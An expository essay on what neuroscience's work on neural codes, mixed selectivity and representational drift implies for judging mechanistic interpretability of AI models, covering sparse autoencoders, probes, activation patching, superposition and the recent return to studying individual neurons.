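# What neuroscience's search for stable neural codes implies for judging AI interpretability

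## What a neural code is and what interpretability looks for

A neural code is a rule that links patterns of brain activity to what they represent, such as the angle of a line or an animal's position in a room. Neuroscientists have looked for such rules since the mid-twentieth century, at first mostly in single neurons and later in large groups of them. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that studies artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots. Its researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. These parts need explaining because developers design only the training process, which then sets the billions of numbers inside the model.

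*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Even a correct label on a part would not meet this definition unless it helped someone predict or change something.

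### Recording neurons and drawing tuning curves

Neurons signal to one another mainly with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and researchers usually summarise a neuron's activity by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. They have two main ways of recording this activity. In electrophysiology, they place thin electrodes in the tissue and sample the voltage 20,000 times a second or more. An electrode picks up several cells at once, so software has to assign each spike to a cell by its shape, and it sometimes misses spikes or assigns them to the wrong cell. In calcium imaging, researchers use neurons that produce a fluorescent protein, which brightens when the cell fires and its calcium level rises. A microscope films the glow, usually at 1 to 30 frames a second.

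Imaging can record more than a million cells at once, about a hundred times as many as electrodes can, according to *Closed-loop experiments and brain machine interfaces with multiphoton microscopy*. But the glow it measures is a slow and indirect trace of the spikes. A burst of spikes can look ten times larger in imaging than the same number of isolated spikes, while the two count equally in an electrode recording (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021, *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*).

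Experimenters find out what a neuron responds to by varying one property of a stimulus and measuring the neuron's firing rate. *Tuning in to How Neurons Distinguish between Stimuli* (Inman, 2006) gives the textbook case of stripes shown to a cat. Vertical stripes make one set of neurons fire rapidly, horizontal stripes do the same for another set, and diagonal stripes make both fire at a moderate rate. A tuning curve plots a neuron's average firing rate against the property being varied, such as the angle of the stripes. In the primary visual cortex, or V1, where David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began this work in the late 1950s, the curve is typically bell-shaped, and the angle at its peak is called the neuron's preferred orientation. Selectivity, or tuning, is how strongly the response depends on the property, so a neuron with a flat curve has none.

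A tuning curve describes how a neuron's activity depends on the stimulus. Interpreting a recording requires the reverse, inferring the stimulus from the activity, and one neuron is rarely enough for that. For example, a neuron may fire equally for two lines tilted by the same amount in opposite directions from its preferred orientation, and the response of a second neuron with a different preferred orientation distinguishes them (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021, *Neural tuning and representational geometry*). Neuroscientists use the term "population code" when information can be read from many neurons together but not from any one of them.

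### Three claims in the word "code"

A researcher who says that neurons "encode" the angle of a line may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives definitions that help distinguish them.

The weakest claim is that the neural response r varies with the variable s. The entropy H(s) measures the uncertainty about s before r is known, and the mutual information I(s;r) measures how much knowing r reduces that uncertainty. The claim holds whenever I(s;r) is above zero, so a tuning curve that is not flat is enough to support it.

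A stronger claim is that someone could read the variable from the activity, which depends on how much information the activity carries about it. Pohl and colleagues define the sensitivity of r to s as I(s;r)/H(s), which is 1 when r determines s exactly. Suppose a line can take four equally likely angles, 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, so that H(s) is 2 bits. A noiseless neuron that fires only for 0° and 45° provides 1 bit, so its sensitivity is 0.5. If we add a second noiseless neuron that fires only for 45° and 90°, each angle produces a different pattern across the pair, and sensitivity rises to 1. In real experiments, researchers estimate sensitivity with a decoder, a simple classifier trained on some of the recordings and tested on the rest. If the decoder beats chance, the activity carries information about the variable. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a better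 decoder might have found it.

Both claims depend on which other variables the experimenter checked. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples, using a variety that turns red as it ripens. Neurons that respond only to colour would seem to represent ripeness. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by varying colour and ripeness separately, using apples that can be ripe and green, and testing for what Pohl and colleagues call invariance, which means that the response to one variable stays the same when others change.

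The strongest claim is that the rest of the brain uses the information, which Pohl and colleagues call functionality. Recordings alone cannot establish this because it is a claim about causes. Activity might spill over from a region that helps an animal choose an apple into a neighbouring region that plays no part in the choice. A decoder could then read the apple's ripeness and the coming decision from the second region, even though the animal would choose the same way without that region. Better evidence comes from interfering with the neurons. In 1990 Daniel Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons in a motion-sensitive area of monkeys' brains. This shifted the monkeys' reports of which way dots were moving towards the direction those neurons were tuned to.

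Some neuroscientists would drop the word "code" altogether. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argues that a spike count stands for a stimulus only given experimental details that the count does not contain. In V1, for example, raising a line's contrast makes a single neuron's tuning curve taller, so the same count may come from a faint line at the preferred orientation or a high-contrast line at a different one. The objection is weaker for populations, because researchers have decoded orientation from many V1 neurons together regardless of contrast. According to Barack and Jaegle (2019), Brette also denies that neural codes represent things in the world or cause anything, while accepting that neural activity corresponds to those things. They reply that Brette misdescribes the causal claims in coding explanations, and that breaking a system down as these explanations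 do remains an essential tool for modelling the brain.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96), and the model converts the result into a score for every possible next token.

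The layers do not replace the vector. Each adds something to it, so that what travels through the model is a running sum, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the stream h:

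h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between tokens. Its attention heads work in parallel, each taking information from the stream at one token and adding it at another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately and contains the hidden units, or artificial neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The resulting number determines how much of a certain vector the MLP adds back to the stream. "Reading" from the stream and "writing" to it refer only to these multiplications and additions. A typical MLP layer has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

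The layers read from and write to the residual stream only through matrix multiplication, so rotating the stream's whole space and the connecting matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The individual numbers in the stream therefore have no special standing as units of meaning, and interpretability researchers look for directions in the space instead.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

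A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a model is thought to represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes features, which are hypotheses about the variables the model uses, from components of the architecture, such as neurons and attention heads. Researchers often identify a feature with a direction v in the model's activity and measure its strength on an input as the dot product of v and the activity. Many artificial neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that seem unrelated, so researchers do not simply treat each neuron as a feature. One hypothesis, superposition, is that neurons are polysemantic because a network stores more features than it has neurons.

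A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for proposing features. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activity of the model they are studying. Its first half turns an activity vector a into a long list of feature strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, almost all of them zero. Its second half tries to rebuild a from the few that remain, as a sum â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction. In a common version, training minimises

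‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, whose weight λ the researcher chooses, penalizes using many features at once. The set of directions is the SAE's dictionary, which can be very large. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, examined one with about 131,000 entries for a single MLP layer of the open-weight model Llama 3 8B. Researchers name an entry by looking at the texts on which it is active.

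A circuit is a set of connected parts said to carry out one computation. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a tiny hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Real circuits are much messier, and researchers who report one do not usually claim to have found the smallest set of parts that could carry out the computation.

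A probe is a simple classifier that reads a variable from a model's activity, just as a neuroscientist's decoder reads one from a brain's. To learn whether a part of the model matters to behaviour, researchers have to interfere with it. Ablation switches the part off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching replaces its activity with activity from another input. To find where a model stores the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, researchers run it on "The Louvre is in" and save the activity, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one part's activity with the saved values. If the score of "Paris" rises against that of "Rome", that part carries information about the landmark or its location. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching because it is more controlled. Ablation disturbs everything a part contributes, including the information that the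 sentence is in English, while patching between these two prompts changes only what depends on the landmark.

Researchers in neuroscience and interpretability search in two directions. Some start with a variable and look for the activity that goes with it, as neuroscientists did when they asked where the brain represents faces, and as interpretability researchers do when they train a probe. Others start with a unit and ask what it responds to, as Hubel and Wiesel did, and as researchers do when they sort through an SAE's dictionary. The three claims also apply to interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a variable may be decodable from a model's activity without affecting its behaviour.

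### Four meanings of "stable"

To be useful as an explanation, a neural code should hold beyond the recording in which it was found, though "stable" can mean several things.

A code is stable across contexts if the same activity stands for the same thing whatever the task or surroundings. Some neurons' codes are not stable even within a single session. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) mentions cells in the parietal and prefrontal cortex whose tuning to the location of a visual stimulus depends on whether that stimulus is the cue to remember or the one to compare with the cue.

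Stability over time concerns whether the same neurons respond to the same things on different days. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed cells in mice for a month while the animals' performance on a navigation task stayed steady. The cells mostly responded to the same things within a day, but what they responded to changed greatly over the weeks, an example of representational drift. An AI model's weights stay fixed until somebody trains it further, so for models this question arises mainly between versions.

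A code may also be stable or unstable across individuals. In AI, the counterpart of a second animal is a second training run with the same data but different random starting values. The analyst's tools are also trained, so their results can differ between runs even when the model is unchanged. When Paulo and Belrose retrained their large SAE on the same model and data with a different random seed, the two runs shared only 30% of their features.

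That result is partly about the last kind of stability, across methods of analysis. Siegle and colleagues compared 41,578 neurons their institute had imaged in the visual cortex of mice with 11,030 it had recorded with electrodes. The mice were shown the same pictures and patterns in both cases. The stimuli that drove neurons most strongly were similar in the two datasets, but neurons appeared more selective in the imaging data, and a larger share of them responded in the electrode data.

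A code can have one of these kinds of stability and lack another. Suppose an animal sees a line at angle θ. On the first day, neuron A fires at 10 + 10 cos 2θ spikes per second and neuron B at 10 + 10 sin 2θ, so A peaks at 0° and B at 45°. These curves are the same in bright and dim light and in every task. A month later, both curves have shifted by 30°, again in every light and every task. The code is stable across contexts but unstable over time, and a decoder fitted on the first day now estimates every angle 30° too low.

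Whether the code has changed also depends on the analysis. If the two firing rates are the coordinates of a point, the points for all possible angles form the same circle on both days, and the distance between the points for any two angles θ₁ and θ₂ is 20 |sin(θ₁ − θ₂)|. The points for two lines at right angles, for example, are 20 spikes per second apart on both days. A researcher would find a change by tracking preferred orientations but not by comparing distances. Kriegeskorte and Wei make the general point that differently tuned sets of neurons can produce the same geometry. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) similarly reports that SAE features that don't recur across training runs tend to lie within larger groups of directions that do.

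Hu and colleagues see the same history in neuroscience and AI interpretability, with researchers moving from single selective units to patterns across many units and using interventions to test what each contributes. Neuroscientists started earlier, so they have had more time to learn which kinds of evidence are unreliable. Which standards of explanation misled them, and do interpretability researchers rely on the same ones?

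## Neurons that respond to several things at once

For much of the twentieth century, neuroscientists considered a neuron explained when they knew what it responded to. They would record from one cell, try stimuli until one made it fire strongly, and describe the cell by that stimulus. This standard led to some of the best-known discoveries about the brain, but it also led researchers to set aside many of the cells they recorded because they couldn't describe them this way.

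### The single-neuron doctrine

Hubel and Wiesel's work on V1 was the model for this approach. By 1962 they had distinguished "simple" cells, which respond to a line at one angle in one small area of the visual field, from "complex" cells, which respond to that angle anywhere within a larger area. They suggested that cells become selective by combining the outputs of less selective ones. For example, a row of cells that each respond to a spot of light could drive a cell that responds to a line. Later researchers extended the idea to the whole visual system. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* summarises the standard picture, in which processing starts with orientation, colour and contrast in V1 and ends with faces, bodies and objects in the inferotemporal cortex, in the lower temporal lobe.

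Horace Barlow turned the approach into a theory in 1972, which he called a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He proposed that what we perceive corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. In his account, faster firing means greater certainty that the thing is present. A scene would activate several of these neurons at once, much as a sentence uses several words. If Barlow was right, a list of what each high-level neuron responds to would largely explain perception.

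Later recordings seemed to support this. Charles Gross and colleagues described cells in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys that responded to faces and hardly at all to other objects. In 2006 Doris Tsao and colleagues reported a patch of monkey cortex where 97% of the visually responsive cells were selective for faces. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from people with epilepsy who had electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. In 2005 they described a neuron that fired for various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and another that fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Such neurons became known as concept cells.

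But even these cells do not stand for one thing each. Quian Quiroga's team could show each patient only about a hundred pictures. In 2006, Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated from how rarely the cells responded that each would respond to 50 to 150 of the many thousands of things a person can recognise. The Aniston neuron also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao found that each face cell's firing rate follows a combination of many measurements of a face's shape and appearance. Very different faces can therefore produce the same response in one cell, though Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the face from the combined responses of about 200 cells.

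The doctrine was right that strong selectivity exists, and experimenters did not create it by looking only for the categories they expected. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained artificial networks to predict brain scans from the pictures people were viewing, without giving the networks labels for what the pictures showed. Units in the networks still became detectors for faces and for words. Each point on such a scan covers a very large number of neurons, so this is evidence about regions, not single cells. Even for regions, the labels are incomplete, because *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* reports that areas known for one category also respond to more diverse features.

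### Pure, linear and nonlinear mixing

Suppose an animal sees shapes that vary in two ways. Let a be 0 for a circle and 1 for a square, and let b be 0 for black and 1 for red. We can write any neuron's average firing rate for the four possible shapes as

r = r₀ + αa + βb + γab

A neuron has pure selectivity if it depends on only one variable, so that γ is zero and so is either α or β. It has linear mixed selectivity if α and β are both nonzero and γ is zero, because the effects of shape and colour then add up. If γ is not zero, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. For example, if a neuron fires at 5 spikes per second for a black circle, 9 for a black square and 11 for a red circle, a linear response to a red square would be 15. A rate of 25 would make the neuron nonlinear, with γ = 10.

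Tuning curves can miss nonlinear neurons entirely. For example, a neuron might fire at 10 spikes per second for red squares and black circles, and not at all for black squares and red circles. Its average rate would be 5 spikes per second for each shape and each colour. Both tuning curves would be flat, so an experimenter would class the neuron as unselective. But anyone who knew the colour from another cell could work out the shape from this one.

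Nonlinear neurons also let the cells that receive their output perform new computations. A receiving cell is roughly a linear readout, which adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort four shapes into those that should make it fire and those that should not. Given one pure neuron for a and one for b, a linear readout can make 14 of these sortings. The exceptions are exclusive-or, firing when exactly one of a and b is 1, and its reverse.

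The readout fires for both black squares and red circles only if w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. It stays off for black circles only if θ ≥ 0, and for red squares only if w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. But the first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, and 2θ ≥ θ because θ ≥ 0, so no choice of weights works.

With a third neuron that fires in proportion to ab, the readout can compute a + b − 2ab. This sum is 1 for the black square and the red circle and 0 for the other two shapes, so a threshold of one half gives exclusive-or. All 16 sortings are now possible, because the four patterns of activity no longer lie in one plane. A third neuron that fired in proportion to a + b would not make any new sortings possible, because the readout can already add a and b.

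Mixing may have a second benefit. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman show in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that it can protect a code against noise. With two shapes and two colours, a code could have one neuron for each shape and one for each colour, or it could have one neuron for each combination of shape and colour. Both codes need four neurons, but any given object activates two in the first code and only one in the second. The patterns for a red square and a black square are √2 apart in both codes, so the mixed code achieves the same separation with half the energy, measured as the sum of squared firing rates. If there are K features and each neuron combines O of them, the squared distance between the closest patterns per unit of energy is 2O/K, which grows with the amount of mixing.

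The drawback of mixing is that it requires many more neurons. To represent six features with ten values each, a pure code needs 60 neurons and a fully mixed one needs a million. Johnston and colleagues also found nonlinear mixing in recordings where it would not have helped a linear readout with the animal's task, which suggests that flexible readout is not the only reason for mixing.

### Mixed neurons in the prefrontal cortex

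The best-known evidence comes from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and short-term memory. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings of 237 neurons from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four objects, then after a delay one of the other three, and had to remember both in order. In some blocks of trials, the monkey then saw a second sequence and had to report whether it matched the first. In others, it saw three objects together and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

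Many of the neurons did not fit a simple description. One responded to a particular object when it came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks than in recall blocks. Another responded mostly to two of the objects when they came second, but only in recall blocks and only after one particular first object.

Rigotti and colleagues then asked what information the population would still carry if no single neuron were selective in the usual sense. They added noise to each neuron's data so that its average rate was the same in recognition and recall blocks, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. By the standard test, none of the neurons now distinguished the two tasks. A linear decoder of the whole population performed at chance early in the trial, but its accuracy rose towards the level for the unaltered data as the monkey had more to remember. The team could also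 decode each object after removing the neurons' selectivity for it. An experimenter who examined only individual tuning curves would have concluded that the population held no information about the task.

The team also estimated the dimensionality of the activity, the number of coordinates needed to specify the patterns for all the conditions. There are 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, ways to sort 24 conditions into two groups. If a linear readout can make N of these sortings, the dimensionality d is about log₂N. As the team included more of the recorded neurons in the analysis, d rose to its maximum of 24. For a simulated population of pure neurons with the same amount of noise, d stayed below 8, which means a linear readout could make fewer than 256 of the sortings.

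To get these numbers, Rigotti and colleagues combined neurons from different sessions as if they had been recorded together, and created extra neurons by reusing real responses with the objects relabelled. Their checks gave no sign that either step inflated the result. High dimensionality alone does not show that individual neurons respond to several things, because 24 groups of cells that each responded to a single condition would also reach 24 dimensions. The team ruled this out by showing that most cells responded to many conditions and that the most selective ones contributed little to the dimensionality.

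To test whether dimensionality was related to behaviour, the team compared the monkeys' correct trials with their errors. Only the recall task had enough errors, which left 12 conditions and 121 neurons. Dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials, even though the team could decode both objects equally well in both cases. The difference in dimensionality disappeared when the team subtracted the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, but not when they subtracted the linear part.

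This links nonlinear mixing to behaviour more closely than decoding alone could, but the link is still a correlation, because nobody altered the mixing to see whether errors followed. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that influences unrelated to the task may have disrupted the neurons on error trials, and that nonlinear neurons are especially sensitive to such influences.

### How common is nonlinear mixing?

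Other recordings from the same part of the brain show much less nonlinear mixing. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied two monkeys that had to judge whether a second square appeared in the same place as a first. They counted a neuron as nonlinear if its location preference changed between the first square and the second. Only 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4%) qualified. Their statistical test would pick out about 5% of neurons by chance, so the parietal figure alone is not evidence of nonlinear mixing.

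Dang and colleagues also found no drop in nonlinear mixing on error trials. The average score for prefrontal neurons was 0.95 when the monkeys were right and 0.96 when they were wrong. They point out that the neurons showed little mixing to begin with and that there were fewer error trials to analyse, which weakens this result as evidence against Rigotti and colleagues. The prefrontal score did rise during a session, from 0.99 to 1.15, while the monkeys' performance improved.

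The disagreement is partly about what to count. Dang and colleagues tested one pair of variables at a time, and their result depended on the pair. When they compared location preferences during the first square with those during the delay after it, 11.5% of prefrontal neurons were nonlinear. For location and reward, the share was close to chance. Rigotti and colleagues had three variables and 24 conditions, so a neuron could be mixed in many more ways.

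Whether a neuron is "pure" or "mixed" depends on the experimenter's list of variables. The neuron that fires for red squares and black circles is nonlinearly mixed if we describe the shapes by a and b. If we add a third variable, whether a and b are equal, the same neuron is pure. Both descriptions are valid, and we cannot choose between them from the neuron's firing rates. The choice should depend on which variables help to explain what the rest of the brain does with the signal.

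Some neurons respond to only one of the variables an experimenter defines. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, a study of monkeys comparing two numbers, found prefrontal neurons that responded only to number or only to the decision, alongside others that mixed the two. The decision occupied a low-dimensional part of the population's activity that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen, and the readout generalised to new pairs. Brains can use both high-dimensional activity, which helps a readout make arbitrary distinctions, and low-dimensional activity, which makes it easier to apply a rule to new cases.

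### Mixed cells and populations without categories

Mixing is a property of a single cell, whereas categories depend on how the cells in a population compare with one another. Suppose half the neurons in a region respond to a + b and the other half to a − b. They all mix shape and colour, yet they form two groups. If the weights α and β instead vary continuously from cell to cell, so that all directions in the plane of α and β are equally common, there are no groups, but some cells will look like specialists by chance. If we call a cell pure when its direction is within 10° of one of the axes, then 22% of the cells are pure (80° out of 360°). An experimenter who kept only those cells would report separate shape and colour neurons in a population that has no such division.

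Vaccari and colleagues conflate the two properties when they say that mixed selectivity results in neural populations without categories. Mixed selectivity may often have that result, but researchers need to test for categories directly.

The case for categories is strongest in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, analysed 1,008 neurons from monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. They treated each neuron's responses to the nine or ten types of trial as a point in a space with one axis per type, looked for clusters, and only then matched the clusters to candidate variables. The best match with four variables was the value of each of the two juices on offer, the value of the chosen juice, and which juice the monkey chose. A stricter criterion favoured two variables,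 so the number of categories is less certain than their existence. Hirokawa and colleagues also found categories in this region in rats.

Blanchard and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion for monkeys choosing between two gambles, one of which was "informative", meaning that the animal would learn the outcome early. They measured how strongly each neuron responded to the stakes and to informativeness, and found no clustering along those two axes. Onken and colleagues reply that the neurons may instead have represented the value of the informative gamble and the value of the uninformative one. Each neuron would then respond to both tested variables and look mixed, like the a + b and a − b cells above, despite belonging to a clear category. The analysis could therefore have missed a real category, but the reply doesn't show that it did.

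The widest survey so far, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024), covers 43 regions of the mouse cortex. It uses about 14,000 neurons that a consortium of laboratories recorded while mice turned a wheel to move a picture to the centre of a screen. *Nature* published a later version in July 2026. For each neuron, the team estimated how strongly its activity depended on eight variables, including the picture's side and contrast, the reward, and the mouse's choice and whisker movement. These eight estimates place each neuron at a point in an eight-dimensional space.

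An algorithm then sorted each region's neurons into groups. Such algorithms find groups in any cloud of points, so the team compared the result with random clouds of the same overall shape, some of which also appeared to contain groups. Among regions with enough neurons to test, only three were more clustered than chance: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and one part of the primary touch area. Even in these regions, the groups did not correspond to single variables. In the visual area, they depended on contrast, whisker movement, the animal's choice and which side the picture had recently appeared on more often.

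The team did find clusters when it pooled neurons from regions that showed none on their own. The clusters appeared in two of four larger groups of regions and in the cortex as a whole. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Posani compares this to a map of voters, where whole areas lean one way but each contains a mix of opinions. Evidence that a region specialises therefore doesn't show that its individual cells do.

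Posani and colleagues also worked out why clustering matters for computation. If neurons fall into k perfectly uniform groups, each group acts like one large neuron, and the population can have at most k dimensions. Variation within the groups raises the limit. For k randomly placed groups with spread σ, and M conditions, the greatest effective number of dimensions is

M·k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

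With 16 conditions and four groups, the formula gives about 3 when the groups are uniform (σ = 0) and about 7.8 when σ = 1. The data fitted it fairly well. In almost every region, a linear readout could also separate the conditions that the region distinguished at all in at least 90% of the two-way splits tested.

The survey may have missed some categories. The eight variables accounted for only 16% of the variation in a neuron's activity on average, so categories could exist along variables nobody measured. The mice also performed only one simple task, which they had practised heavily. Posani and colleagues note that artificial networks can solve simple tasks without specialised groups of units but need them for complex ones, and that a harder set of tasks might reveal more categories in the cortex. The survey therefore doesn't overturn the orbitofrontal findings, which come from other species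 and other tasks. But it gives reason not to assume that a cortical region has categories before someone has tested for them.

### The neurons left out

The single-neuron standard worked well for the cells that met it, but it led researchers to disregard the rest. Stefano Fusi, a senior author of both the prefrontal study and the mouse survey, says that the field spent decades "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood". Recording methods made the selection worse. Liam Paninski, who also worked on the survey, told The Transmitter, for *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, that a single electrode lowered into the brain can miss quieter cells that respond to a range of stimuli. The cells in the literature were therefore a biased sample, selected partly for their clear tuning.

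In the prefrontal recordings, the population still carried information about the task after the team had removed every neuron's separate selectivity for it. Interpretability researchers who describe only the tidiest parts of a model, and leave out its polysemantic neurons, risk missing such information. They can make a catalogue of well-described units much more informative by also reporting how many units they left out and testing what can be decoded from them.

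## Whether artificial neurons mix meanings as brain cells do

A well-known artificial neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Because of neurons like this one, which respond to unrelated things, many researchers stopped studying neurons and turned to the features that sparse autoencoders find. In 2026 several groups went back to neurons and reported that most of them have one main function.

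Considering why a neuron might respond to several things helps in judging that claim. There are at least three possible reasons, and they lead to different predictions.

### Mixed selectivity, superposition and misdescription

An artificial neuron may have nonlinear mixed selectivity, like many of the prefrontal cells that Rigotti and colleagues recorded. If so, it combines variables that matter together, and a readout uses the combination. Adding neurons to the network should not remove the mixing, because this kind of mixing requires many neurons.

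Superposition does the opposite and saves neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. Suppose a network with four neurons must represent six unrelated things. Four neurons form six different pairs, so each thing can have its own pair, and each neuron responds to three things. A readout for one thing adds up the activity of its two neurons and fires if the total is above 1.5. When only that thing is present, its readout receives 2 and the others receive 1 or 0, so only the correct readout fires. But if one thing activates neurons 1 and 2 while another activates neurons 3 and 4, all six readouts fire.

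The scheme therefore works only if the things rarely occur together. If that condition holds, it saves many neurons, since 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. If superposition explains the cat-and-car neuron, cats and cars share it only because they rarely interfere with each other. A second training run might well put cats with something else, and a network with more neurons should be able to separate cats from cars.

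Alternatively, the neuron may have one job that researchers have described badly. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives the example of a neuron that detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. If this is the usual explanation, researchers with better tools should keep finding links between the things that share a neuron. The same things should also tend to share a neuron when researchers retrain the network, because the links come from the data.

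### Why researchers moved from neurons to features

The first researchers to look inside deep networks found many neurons that they could label with a concept. In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and found units that responded to human faces and to cats. A year later, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that single units in vision networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. This was an early warning that people can find a theme in almost any set of images that strongly activate a unit.

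Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind then asked whether the units with clear themes were the important ones. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), they borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience. If μ₁ is a unit's average activity for the class of image it responds to most, and μ₂ is its average for all the other classes, its selectivity is

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

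A unit whose activation averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity score of 0.5. The team switched units off and measured how much accuracy the network lost. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of that loss, so the units that were easiest to describe were not the ones that contributed most to accuracy.

Bolei Zhou and colleagues qualified this result later in 2018. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it affects overall accuracy. But they also found that removing one unit can badly damage accuracy on a few classes, and that selectivity helps predict this damage. Removing a cat unit, for example, might make the network much worse at recognising cats while barely changing its average accuracy over a thousand classes. Together, the two results are a reason to distrust any single number for a neuron's importance.

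Neurons looked less interpretable in language models than in vision models. Cammarata recalls two attempts to measure this in 2023. Researchers at Anthropic scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Superposition could explain these results, and SAEs gave researchers a way to continue, so much of the field moved from studying neurons to studying features.

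### The return to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work compared neurons with SAE features unfairly. It used the output of an MLP, the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream, instead of the activities of the neurons inside the MLP. Those activities are natural units to analyze, unlike the individual numbers in the output vector or the residual stream, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input.

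They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. The model read the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents" or "The parent", and the team measured its preference m for the correct verb form over the incorrect one ("are" over "is", for example). They used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributed to this preference. They then kept the top-scoring neurons, fixed the others at their average activity, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. The faithfulness of the set of neurons they kept is

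(m with the set − m with no neurons) / (m for the whole model − m with no neurons)

A score of 1 means that the set reproduces the whole model's preference. A set of about 200 neurons scored close to 1, and removing only those neurons destroyed most of the preference. SAE features did no better with a set of the same size. Using the neurons' own activity instead of the MLP's output made the sets about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating contributions then closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

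This result shows that few neurons matter for one grammatical choice, but not that each has only one meaning. A neuron that helps choose between "is" and "are" could do something unrelated elsewhere. Arora and colleagues came closer to testing this when they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups. Changing the activity of five of these groups changed the model's top answer in the way the descriptions suggested. For example, when the team suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. This is good evidence for the descriptions, but it covers fewer than a tenth of the 257 neurons.

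Cammarata makes a much broader claim in an October 2026 essay. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Neurons in recent models can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and Cammarata counts the two sides separately. A neuron with one job when positive and a different job when negative would count as two clean poles, though many earlier researchers would have called it polysemantic.

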